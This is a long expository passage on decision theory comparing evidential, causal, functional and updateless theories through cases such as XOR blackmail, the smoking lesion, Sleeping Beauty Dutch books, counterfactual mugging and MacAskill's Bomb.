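Wells then tries to repair the example by letting bettors pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series. Eva pays, because she would rather win an average of 70 cents a game than lose 70 cents. The repair fails because Casey pays too. Suppose the predictor tells her that she will lose. The Yankees will win only if she bets on the Red Sox, so she considers a Yankees win exactly as likely as her betting on the Red Sox. Under CDT, she should bet on the Yankees only if that probability is above two in three, but it is low if she is confident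 that she will bet on the Yankees. She is in the same predicament as the man in Damascus, and she can't count on always betting on the Yankees.

Arntzenius acknowledges in a footnote that he assumes the causal bettor has no idea which bet she will make. This assumption isn't necessary in Newcomb Coin Toss, because taking the box for free causally dominates buying it whatever Casey expects to do.

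### Who can collect the fee

An adversary profits from Eva only if he sells her the blindfold, and his profit depends on what else he has to pay for. In Viewcomb, the person who fills the boxes gains nothing by selling it. If Eva pays the full $799,000, he still gives her an average of $900,000, so he loses $101,000 on average, the same as if she had looked and taken both boxes. An outsider who only controls access to the opaque box could keep the whole fee.

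In Newcomb Coin Toss, someone who supplied the check, collected on the invoice and charged the fee would on average make $1,000 from Eva and lose $1,000 to Casey. But Eva expects to lose money, so she would refuse to play if she could. To attract her, he would have to lower the fee to less than $1,000, and then she would make money on average. So he could profit from her only if she had to play.

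An outsider who controls only the light could do better. Before he appears, Eva has a box worth $1,000 to her. Once he offers her a choice between seeing the light and paying him $2,000, she expects a net loss of $1,000, even though the contents of the box haven't changed. She knows that she won't look at the light and then take the box for free, although she could.

Agents who follow CDT might also pay to avoid information. In one of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes an agent would take if she had no evidence about them, and puts $1 in that box. Someone else then looks inside and hands her a note identifying the box with the dollar. She thinks the note is 90% likely to be right. If she leaves it unread, she will get the dollar for sure. If she reads it, she will follow it and expect only 90 cents, so CDT tells her to pay up to 10 cents to leave it unread. Skyrms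 argued that Good's proof holds if the states are causal dependency hypotheses, but Schwarz thinks examples like this one suggest otherwise.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case without a predictor. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance tells the agent only that the hand is in one of three neighbouring positions, and the true position is always the middle one. If the hand is at 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54, and two of these are even. A glance therefore always makes her two-thirds confident in the wrong answer to whether the number is odd or even. If a bookmaker sells 60-cent tickets on "odd" and "even" that pay $1 if correct, she will buy the losing ticket if she looks and neither ticket if she doesn't. She should therefore pay up to 60 cents not to see the clock.

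This assumes that she can't tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open, since otherwise she could work out that the hand was at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow accept that this is debatable. They would replace Good's advice with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and to look when that helps one do so. Eva would take both boxes in Viewcomb and buy the box in Newcomb Coin Toss whatever she saw, so their advice gives her no reason to look.

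In all of these cases, the seller also has to make the information hard to avoid, because the agent has no reason to pay him if she can just shut her eyes or throw away a note. He would have to be able to force the information on her, for example by reading it aloud unless she paid, which is close to blackmail.

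## Blackmail and other cases where a choice is evidence but not a cause

Eva pays to avoid seeing a light because of what she would do after seeing it. Under EDT, paying can also be rational when no later choice is involved, because paying would be a sign of something good. David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". The standard example involves no adversary.

### The smoking lesion

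In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, tobacco companies offered an explanation that didn't blame smoking. Some people, they suggested, have a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Suppose someone believes this. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her the following utilities:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
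| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

Smoking is better by 1 whether or not she gets cancer, and she is sure that it won't affect her chances, so CDT recommends it. But she also thinks she has an 80% chance of cancer if she smokes and a 20% chance if she doesn't, because smoking is a sign of the gene. The evidential sums are:

- Smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Don't smoke: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

EDT therefore seems to tell her to give up something she enjoys, even though she is certain that giving it up won't protect her. People disagree about Newcomb's problem, but almost everyone agrees that this is bad advice. Philosophers call the case the smoking lesion.

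The usual reply, known as the tickle defence, works like Eells's argument about metatickles. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, she can notice whether she has the craving before she decides. If she notices it, she already has reason to think she has the gene, and lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence of it. Suppose the craving makes her 80% confident that she will get cancer, whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth −7 and not smoking −8. If she has no craving and puts her risk at 20%, smoking is worth −1 and not smoking −2. EDT recommends smoking in both cases.

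In symbols, with C for cancer, S for smoking and T for the craving (the "tickle"), the defence requires that

P(C | S and T) = P(C | T)

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) compares conditioning on the craving to removing a misleading correlation by holding its confounders fixed. From a causal point of view, a defender of EDT who does this is imitating CDT. The defender can answer that the craving is ordinary evidence, which anyone using conditional probabilities should take into account.

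### When the tickle defence fails

The defence assumes that the gene works only through the craving and that people can tell whether they have the craving. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption with an example in which the gene affects whether someone who intends to smoke actually does so. Smoking could then be evidence of the gene even after the agent has noticed her desires. Ahmed replied that in this case she can choose only whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends trying.

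In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, his blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz accepts this reply but is more worried about the second assumption. Decision theory requires people to choose the act that is best by their actual beliefs and desires, but not to know what those beliefs and desires are, and many psychological theories hold that people often don't know.

Ahmed suggested that someone unaware of her desire to smoke would discover it if, while deliberating, she found herself deciding to smoke. Smoking would then bring no further bad news. Schwarz objects that this discovery comes too late to affect her choice, because she becomes certain that she will smoke only once she has made up her mind. Until then she is only fairly confident, so learning that she will smoke would still be bad news.

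Ahmed also has an argument that assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that smoking would be bad news and that, if she refrains, this will be her reason. Then she learns from refraining only that she tends to follow EDT, which has nothing to do with the gene. So refraining isn't good news, and the case is inconsistent.

Schwarz answers with a case in which the agent doesn't know that smoking would be bad news. She believes the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone with the gene smokes, and by their own preferences they are right to. The agent doesn't have the gene and only slightly enjoys smoking, but she doesn't know either fact. If she refrains, she can be confident that she lacks the gene and won't get cancer, so under EDT she should refrain, while under CDT she should smoke. Schwarz isn't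 fully convinced that the case is coherent, though he can't see what is wrong with it.

### XOR Blackmail

Nobody makes money from the smoker's abstinence. Someone who can predict people's choices, however, can create a similar correlation and charge for it.

In XOR Blackmail, which Levinstein and Soares discuss in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. Suppose the rumour has a 1% chance of being true. A predictor known for his honesty finds out whether it is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He writes only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she will pay. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) His letter explains all this, and his forecasts are never wrong.

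Suppose she follows EDT and receives the letter. If she pays, the house can't have termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the house must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for her to pay. If his forecasts are right 90% of the time, whether or not there are termites, she expects to lose about $2,100 if she pays and about $83,300 if she refuses.

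A follower of CDT refuses to pay, because paying costs $1,000 and has no effect on whether the termites are there. A follower of functional decision theory also refuses.

To see what the letters do to people's finances, compare owners who would pay with owners who wouldn't:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
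| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Among 100 owners who would pay, one has termites, and the predictor writes to the other 99 and collects $99,000. Among 100 who would refuse, one also has termites, and he writes only to that owner and collects nothing. Paying therefore gives no protection against termites and only affects which owners get letters.

The owner's loss is voluntary but not certain, because owners who would pay never hear from the predictor if they have termites. Still, paying never leaves anyone better off than refusing would have.

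The case also involves dynamic inconsistency. Before any letter comes, the owner's willingness to pay is no evidence about termites, so under EDT she should want to be someone who refuses. She would spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, but once she has the letter, she wants to pay.

In *termite dilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, objects to calling this blackmail because that isn't what people normally mean by the word. The predictor makes no threat and didn't put the termites there.

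*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version with higher stakes. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly sends a message on the same terms, asking for $100 million. A system that follows EDT will pay whenever there is no scandal, so the scheme brings the researcher an average of $99.6 million.

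Soares and Fallenstein say that the tickle defence doesn't apply here. Because the researcher is never wrong, refusing after the message arrives implies that there is a scandal, however much the system knows about its own desires. The defence might still help against a predictor who can make mistakes. If a homeowner knew everything the predictor had relied on, she could work out his forecast and then infer from the letter whether she had termites. Paying would give her no further evidence about termites, so under EDT she would refuse. But, as in Newcomb's problem, she would need to know as much about herself as the predictor does.

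A defender of EDT could also reply as Ahmed and Price did about Mary's baseball bets, by comparing only people with the same evidence. Among owners who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. That is accurate, but those who refuse are poorer because their houses have termites, just as Green was poorer because of his eyes. Across all owners, those who would pay do worse by $990 on average.

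### Paying for more bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news, but they think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to show it, because other theories recommend taking one box without treating the choice as news. Functional decision theory recommends it because the theory takes the prediction to depend on the agent's decision procedure. Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, people should do roughly what they would have wanted to commit themselves to at the start of their lives, before anyone had made a prediction.

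Their own example involves no predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads or torture him if it landed tails. While he waits, a light flashes in each of two rounds. After heads, the light is green 90% of the time and red 10% of the time. After tails, these chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red too. The captors erase his memory after he decides, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red.

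John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, he should be less confident, because this might be a second-round light that he rigged himself, or it might have followed a green light in the first round, which would be a good sign.

To see the size of the difference, imagine 200 prisoners, half with heads and half with tails:

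| | Red lights seen by those later freed | Red lights seen by those later tortured | Share seen by the tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| Always pay | 29 | 189 | 86.7% |

Rigging the device adds nine red lights to each group. This makes a red light weaker evidence of torture, because few of the freed prisoners had red lights before. The captors torture 100 of the 200 prisoners whether or not the device is rigged, and the prisoners who pay hand over $218 in total.

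Under EDT, John should pay, since a drop of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of torture is easily worth a dollar. Under CDT and functional decision theory, he should not, because nothing he does can affect the coin. Unlike someone who pays not to look in Newcomb's opaque box, John has no later choice to protect.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare the device to a company that warns people the day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. EDT wouldn't recommend paying for future false alarms, because they don't change the risk of a migraine. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had already paid for false alarms. John pays because paying now is evidence that he paid before.

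A defender of EDT could dispute John's probabilities. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John should learn from seeing red only that he sees red at least once during his captivity. Whether or not the prisoners pay, 118 of the 200 see red at least once and 99 of those 118 are tortured, so John has no reason to pay. The thesis is unpopular, and Isaacs and Levinstein can also get around it by having another coin decide which of the two lights is bright and which is dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and all the major views about such cases agree on the probabilities of 90% and 86.7%.

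Isaacs and Levinstein think the tickle defence doesn't help either, because John's evidence comes from what he chooses and not from any desire he might notice first. Requiring ratifiable acts probably would help, because if John were already sure he would pay, paying would bring no further good news and he would rather keep his dollar. They are wary of that requirement because it sometimes rules out every option, as it did for the man in Damascus.

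Ahmed would accuse a theory of acting like an ostrich only if it recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend such pills. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, but they still think John is making a mistake when he pays. They add that the argument from wealth now favours EDT's opponents, since people who don't pay keep their money and are tortured no more often than those who do.

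### A Dutch book without a predictor

John isn't certain to lose, since a prisoner who sees only green lights pays nothing. Conitzer, who co-invented the Adversarial Offer, used memory loss to construct a case in which followers of EDT are certain to lose.

His scheme is based on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half, because she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say one third, because a third of the possible awakenings follow heads.

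Christopher Hitchcock designed a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin landed tails. Each time she wakes, she pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 if the coin landed heads. A halfer considers both prices fair. After heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and after tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way.

A halfer who follows EDT avoids the Dutch book by declining the ticket. She assumes that she makes the same choice on every awakening, so buying it would gain 10 after heads but lose 20 after tails. Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are both immune to Dutch books. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing against Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem.

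Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, points out that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. In his version, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday, but the colour of her room varies. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

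| Coins | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| White, grey | White | Grey |
| White, opposite | White | Black |
| Black, opposite | Black | White |
| Black, grey | Black | Grey |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four rows contain exactly one white room, so she gives each of those rows a probability of one third. Halfers and thirders agree about this. She is therefore two-thirds confident that the second coin landed on opposite, and she would be equally confident if she woke in a black room.

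A bookmaker offers her one ticket on Sunday, for 20, which pays 42 if the coin lands on grey. He offers her another whenever she wakes in a white or black room, for 24, which pays 33 if it landed on opposite. If she always accepts, these are her gains and losses:

| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | 22 | −20 |
| Tickets in white or black rooms | −24 | 9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

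Followers of both theories buy the Sunday ticket, which is worth 21 on average. In the white room, a follower of CDT values the second ticket at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24 for it. A follower of EDT reasons that if she buys it here, she would also buy it in a black room, because the two situations are exactly alike except for the colour. Buying therefore gains her 18 if the coin landed on opposite and loses her 24 if it landed on grey:

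2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

So she buys the second ticket in both rooms and is certain to lose 2. On Sunday, she could have calculated that always buying it loses 3 on average.

According to Conitzer, her mistake is to count a biased selection of black rooms. When she is in a white room, she also counts the result of buying in the black room on the other day. But being in a white room rules out a black Monday followed by a grey Tuesday, the only case where buying in a black room loses money.

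The bookmaker doesn't need predictions or private information. He can go to sleep alongside Beauty and lose his memory as she does, and he can tell her his whole strategy on Sunday.

### Are the two rooms alike?

The scheme works only if Beauty treats her choice in a white room as evidence of her choice in a black one, but she doesn't need to be certain of the connection. With these payoffs, she will buy the ticket if buying it, compared with refusing, raises her probability that she also buys in the other room by more than 1/3.

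A defender of EDT could insist that a choice is evidence only about situations the agent can't tell apart from her present one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies a form of EDT that works this way. A player considering a different move assumes that she would make the same change wherever she has the same information, but that her other moves would stay the same. Beauty would then refuse the second ticket, for the same reason a follower of CDT would.

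Conitzer finds this restriction unreasonable as a general rule. If Kim is kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference between the two sides. The restriction would make sense if Beauty learned from a brain scan that she uses separate regions to decide in white and black rooms. But she might instead learn that colour has no influence on her decisions, and the scheme counts against EDT if it works in even one such case.

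Becoming a thirder would not help her either. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives a simpler game for thirders who follow EDT, using the original Sleeping Beauty problem. On each awakening, Beauty can choose "Left", which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or "Right", which pays 2 if it landed tails. Always choosing Left is worth 2.5 on average, and always choosing Right is worth 2. But a thirder who follows EDT gives tails a probability of two thirds and also counts its payoff twice, once for each awakening. She values Right at 2/3 × 4, or about 2.67, and Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.67, so she chooses Right.

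Conitzer's scheme also works without memory loss. He replaces Beauty with two people who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black rooms, and together they lose 2 on the same bets. He admits that a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality, since rational people can do badly together in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike the prisoners, though, these two want the same thing. Schwarz excuses his two clones on the grounds that each controlled only one of the choices. That excuse is less convincing for followers of EDT, who calculate as if each choice settled both.

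Conitzer also considers restricting EDT to cases where a choice is evidence about something in the environment, such as a lesion or a prediction, and not about other choices. He doubts that anyone can draw this line coherently.

Defenders of EDT can use the time-slice reply here too, because Beauty makes her choices at different times. They can also point out that CDT has similar trouble with Sleeping Beauty. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for thirders who follow CDT, in a more general version of the problem. Since Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for halfers who follow CDT, a causal decision theorist would be open to a Dutch book whether she was a halfer or a thirder.

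## How updateless and functional decision theories choose

On Sunday, Beauty can calculate that always buying Conitzer's second ticket would lose her 3 on average. If she follows EDT, she buys it anyway when she wakes, because her probabilities have changed. Under updateless decision theory, she would stick to Sunday's calculation. Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related.

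### Ranking policies by prior probabilities

A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule for ranking policies:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, each E is a possible history of the world, and U(E) is that history's utility. M(f, E) is the probability that the agent gives to E, before observing anything, if it follows f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total. When it later observes X, it does f*(X), the act that f* assigns to X. The observation determines which part of the policy the agent carries out, but doesn't change how it ranks policies.

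An updateless agent can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white, and the agent scores points for predicting the chance that the next ball is red. The best policy is to give the share of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the agent answers 4/9, as it would if it had updated its probabilities in the usual way. Updateless reasoning and ordinary updating can lead to different choices when someone's behaviour in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another.

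### Paying when it no longer helps

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these values:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected winnings |
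|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

An updateless agent who sees the million therefore leaves the $1,000. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. This time a follower of EDT does the same, because she can already see what is in the box, so her choice is no longer evidence about it. The predictor can foresee this, so followers of either theory usually find the second box empty.

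Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers him a lift if he promises to withdraw $1,000 for her in the city. She can't enforce the promise, but she can tell whether he is lying 99% of the time. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. A traveller whose policy is to pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while one whose policy is to refuse loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

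Once the hitchhiker is in the city, paying can't help him get there, so under CDT he should keep his money. He should also keep it under EDT, because he already knows he is safe and paying would only be evidence that he is $1,000 poorer. If he knows in the desert that he will reason like this, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him there. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the way the stories are told influences people who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Cheating someone who saved your life also seems immoral, while outwitting a predictor doesn't.

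The traveller and the one-boxer at least receive something large. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent pays and gets nothing. A predictor known to be honest tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and he asks her for $100. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

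0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent pays.

Under CDT she refuses, because handing over $100 causes nothing good. Under EDT she also refuses. Paying may be excellent evidence that she would have received $10,000 after heads, but she knows the coin landed tails. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, classes this as dynamic inconsistency, since followers of both theories would have agreed to the deal before the toss. They might have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they later refused. Nesov rules out such a contract by having the agent hear about the game only after the coin has landed. She will also never meet the predictor again, so reputation gives her no reason to pay.

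In a symmetrical version, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if he predicted that she would have paid after the opposite result. Someone who would pay in both cases makes $9,900 for certain, and someone who would refuse in both makes nothing. A follower of CDT would still refuse. A follower of EDT would pay if she took her choice after heads as evidence of what she would have done after tails, as Beauty did with the white and black rooms.

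The best policy also depends on which predictors the agent thought she might meet. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Let p be the prior probability that she meets the second predictor and not the first. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%.

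### Two twins and one decision

FDT reaches similar conclusions by changing what the agent supposes when she compares her options. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way. Each twin's payoffs are:

| | Other twin cooperates | Other twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
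| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As with the two prisoners who think alike, twins who follow CDT both defect, and each leaves with $1,000. Twins who follow EDT each treat their own choice as evidence of the other's, so they cooperate.

A follower of FDT also cooperates, but for a different reason. She thinks of her decision procedure as a mathematical function that her twin is also computing. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. In the same way, if the function's output were "defect", she and her twin would both defect. She therefore compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection.

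Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so the forecast depends on that function's output, and FDT recommends taking one box. The gene in the smoking lesion problem doesn't model anyone's reasoning. An FDT agent therefore treats her cancer risk as the same whether or not she smokes, and chooses to smoke.

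The two problems also differ under CDT. Before the predictor makes the forecast, a follower of CDT would bind herself to take only the opaque box, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because not smoking wouldn't make her any healthier.

In simplified notation, these are the quantities that the three theories maximize:

- EDT: E(V | observation = x, act = a)
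- CDT: E(V | observation = x, do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

E(V) is expected utility, and F(x) is the output of the agent's decision function when she observes x. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a value and changes only what depends on that variable. CDT applies it to a physical act, while FDT applies it to the function's output, so a twin's choice or a predictor's forecast can also change.

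The FDT formula also doesn't condition on x. An agent who sees the million in the transparent box asks what would happen if her function's output for that observation were "take both". The predictor would then probably have left the box empty, so she leaves the $1,000. The same reasoning leads her to pay the driver and Nesov's predictor, and to refuse the demand in the termite letter.

### Agreeing with one's later self

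Some of the earlier schemes made money because the agents expected to disagree with their later selves. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer paid 20 cents on Monday to stop himself from buying a box on Tuesday. Eva paid $2,000 not to see a light, because she knew she would make an expensive purchase after seeing it.

An updateless agent ranks complete plans once, using a single set of probabilities, and follows the best one. In the Adversarial Offer, buying a box is worth −25 cents, paying to cancel is worth −20 cents, and refusing both offers is worth nothing, so the agent refuses both. In Eva's game, looking at the light and then taking the box for free is worth $1,000, while paying to avoid the light and then taking the box is worth −$1,000. The agent therefore looks, and takes the box whether the light is on or off.

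In general, a plan that leads to the same results as another but costs more has a lower expected utility, so it can't be the best. An agent who knows that she will carry out the best plan therefore has no reason to pay for protection against her later choices. Policy-CDT offers only part of this protection, because it holds the seller's forecast fixed and one of his boxes still looks worth buying. An updateless agent instead supposes that the forecast would be different if her policy were different.

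Yudkowsky and Soares take this as an argument for FDT. They think the correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises its followers to stop using it in future problems of this kind if they can. James Joyce and some other causal decision theorists accept that CDT gives this advice and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

The agent may still have to carry out a plan after learning that it will turn out terribly. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a problem called Bomb. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if a simulation of her chose the right-hand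 box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note predicting that she would take the right-hand box.

Under FDT, the woman should take the bomb. If her function's output were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen "left" too, and the box would have been empty. A policy of choosing "right" costs $100 nearly every time, while a policy of choosing "left" costs no money and leads to her burning to death in one case in a trillion trillion. Choosing "left" is therefore better unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100.

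MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. FDT violates this principle here and also when it recommends leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box, so anyone who accepts the principle has to reject that advice too.

Abram Demski, who designed the bets against CDT during deliberation, replied that a decision problem should include how people come to be in it. Bomb's description includes the predictor's error rate, so it also covers the cases in which she was right. If those cases count, taking the left-hand box is the best policy. MacAskill answers that prior probabilities are a poor guide for someone who has since learned more. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has found that she prefers hummus should obviously choose hummus. Demski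 agrees about the sandwich, because the best policy is to choose whichever one she turns out to like. Bomb remains uncomfortable, though, because the best policy there still has the woman take the left-hand box and burn.

Another reader pointed out that the example depends on what the simulation sees. If the simulated woman sees an empty left-hand box, the best policy is to take that box when it is empty and pay the $100 when it holds a bomb, so an updateless agent would survive. The example works against updateless theories only if the simulated woman also sees a bomb.

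Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Once a blackmailer has threatened to ruin someone unless he pays $1, the victim is far better off paying than refusing. Followers of FDT may receive fewer threats, but Schwarz doesn't see why this matters to someone who has received one. He suggests that pride could make people equally hard to blackmail, since a follower of CDT who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay. Similarly, a follower of CDT who cares about her twin will cooperate with her in a prisoner's dilemma.

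Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT who has none. The man already exists and can't lose that by remaining childless, even if, as a defender of FDT can say, he owes his existence to this way of choosing.

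### What would the function have done?

An agent following FDT has to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. What the agent supposes is mathematically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 not being 7336. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to assign probabilities under such a supposition. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. FDT recommends taking only the opaque box, so from the supposition that it recommends taking both, one could prove that the opaque box is empty and also that it holds a million dollars.

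Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is an open problem, but reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. People can also judge, to some extent, how a predictor would respond to a different choice. Their formula takes a map of these dependencies as given, much as CDT's takes a map of causes, but researchers have better-developed methods for finding causes.

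MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note". He grants that a lot of work might fill in some of what is missing, but sees little reason to do it, because any version of FDT would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs. He gives the example of two calculators, one of which displays a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means to their users. He thinks that whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm depends on interpretation in the same way.

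Many predictors don't use anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take two, a predictor could do better than chance just by asking people where they came from. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) compares a predictor who tests for a gene with one who runs a simulation. Even if the two methods always give the same prediction, FDT recommends taking two boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second.

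The agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm's output was "smoke". But in the smoking lesion problem, learning this would be evidence that she has the gene, so she would refrain from smoking, a result FDT's supporters want to avoid.

Demski thinks updateless theory can answer much of this criticism without settling how to reason about impossible outputs. If a problem specifies how each policy affects the predictor, as Nesov's does, one can calculate which policy is best. He acknowledges that this doesn't cover problems with several agents or with agents who are uncertain about logic.

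### Changing the act or changing the theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes supposing that an agent acts differently while everything her act doesn't affect stays the same from supposing that she follows a different decision theory. The two are easy to confuse, but following a different theory could also change the prediction, for instance if the predictor studies her eye movements or brain activity and these reflect how she thinks.

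Sjölander compares theories by asking which one a policymaker should promote if she wanted people to be as well off as possible on average. Let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two boxes when people follow CDT than when they follow EDT. Followers of CDT gain x for certain but lose Δ × z on average, so they do better than followers of EDT if

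Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes, the cutoff is 0.001. If the predictor goes only by age, sex and education, Δ is zero and followers of CDT get $1,000 more than followers of EDT. If the theory fully determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and followers of EDT get $999,000 more.

So a policymaker deciding which theory to promote needs to know whether predictions would change if people began to think differently, not just how accurate past predictions were. FDT involves a third supposition, in which the agent keeps her theory but its output is different. Sjölander doesn't model this. Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent ask what would happen if she used another function. They concluded that this doesn't avoid the difficulty, because she would still have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one.

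### Sticking to a plan

Updateless choice resembles the older idea of resolute choice, in which people follow a plan they have adopted even if they would otherwise prefer to do something else. Resolute choice would defeat the dean's revised money pump, because the candidate could decide to refuse every offer and keep his original contract without paying anything. Gustafsson argues that resolute choice isn't a good answer to money pumps under any interpretation.

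The candidate might follow the plan even though he now prefers to swap. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a person's preferences should already reflect everything he cares about. The plan may have been the best way to get what he wanted when he adopted it, but by the last offer it no longer is. The candidate might also change his preferences when he adopts the plan, but if he has to give up his old preferences to avoid losing money, there was probably something wrong with them. Or the plan might make him unable to swap. Gustafsson finds this implausible, and adds that the ability to bind oneself would be an extra option that the original problem doesn't include.

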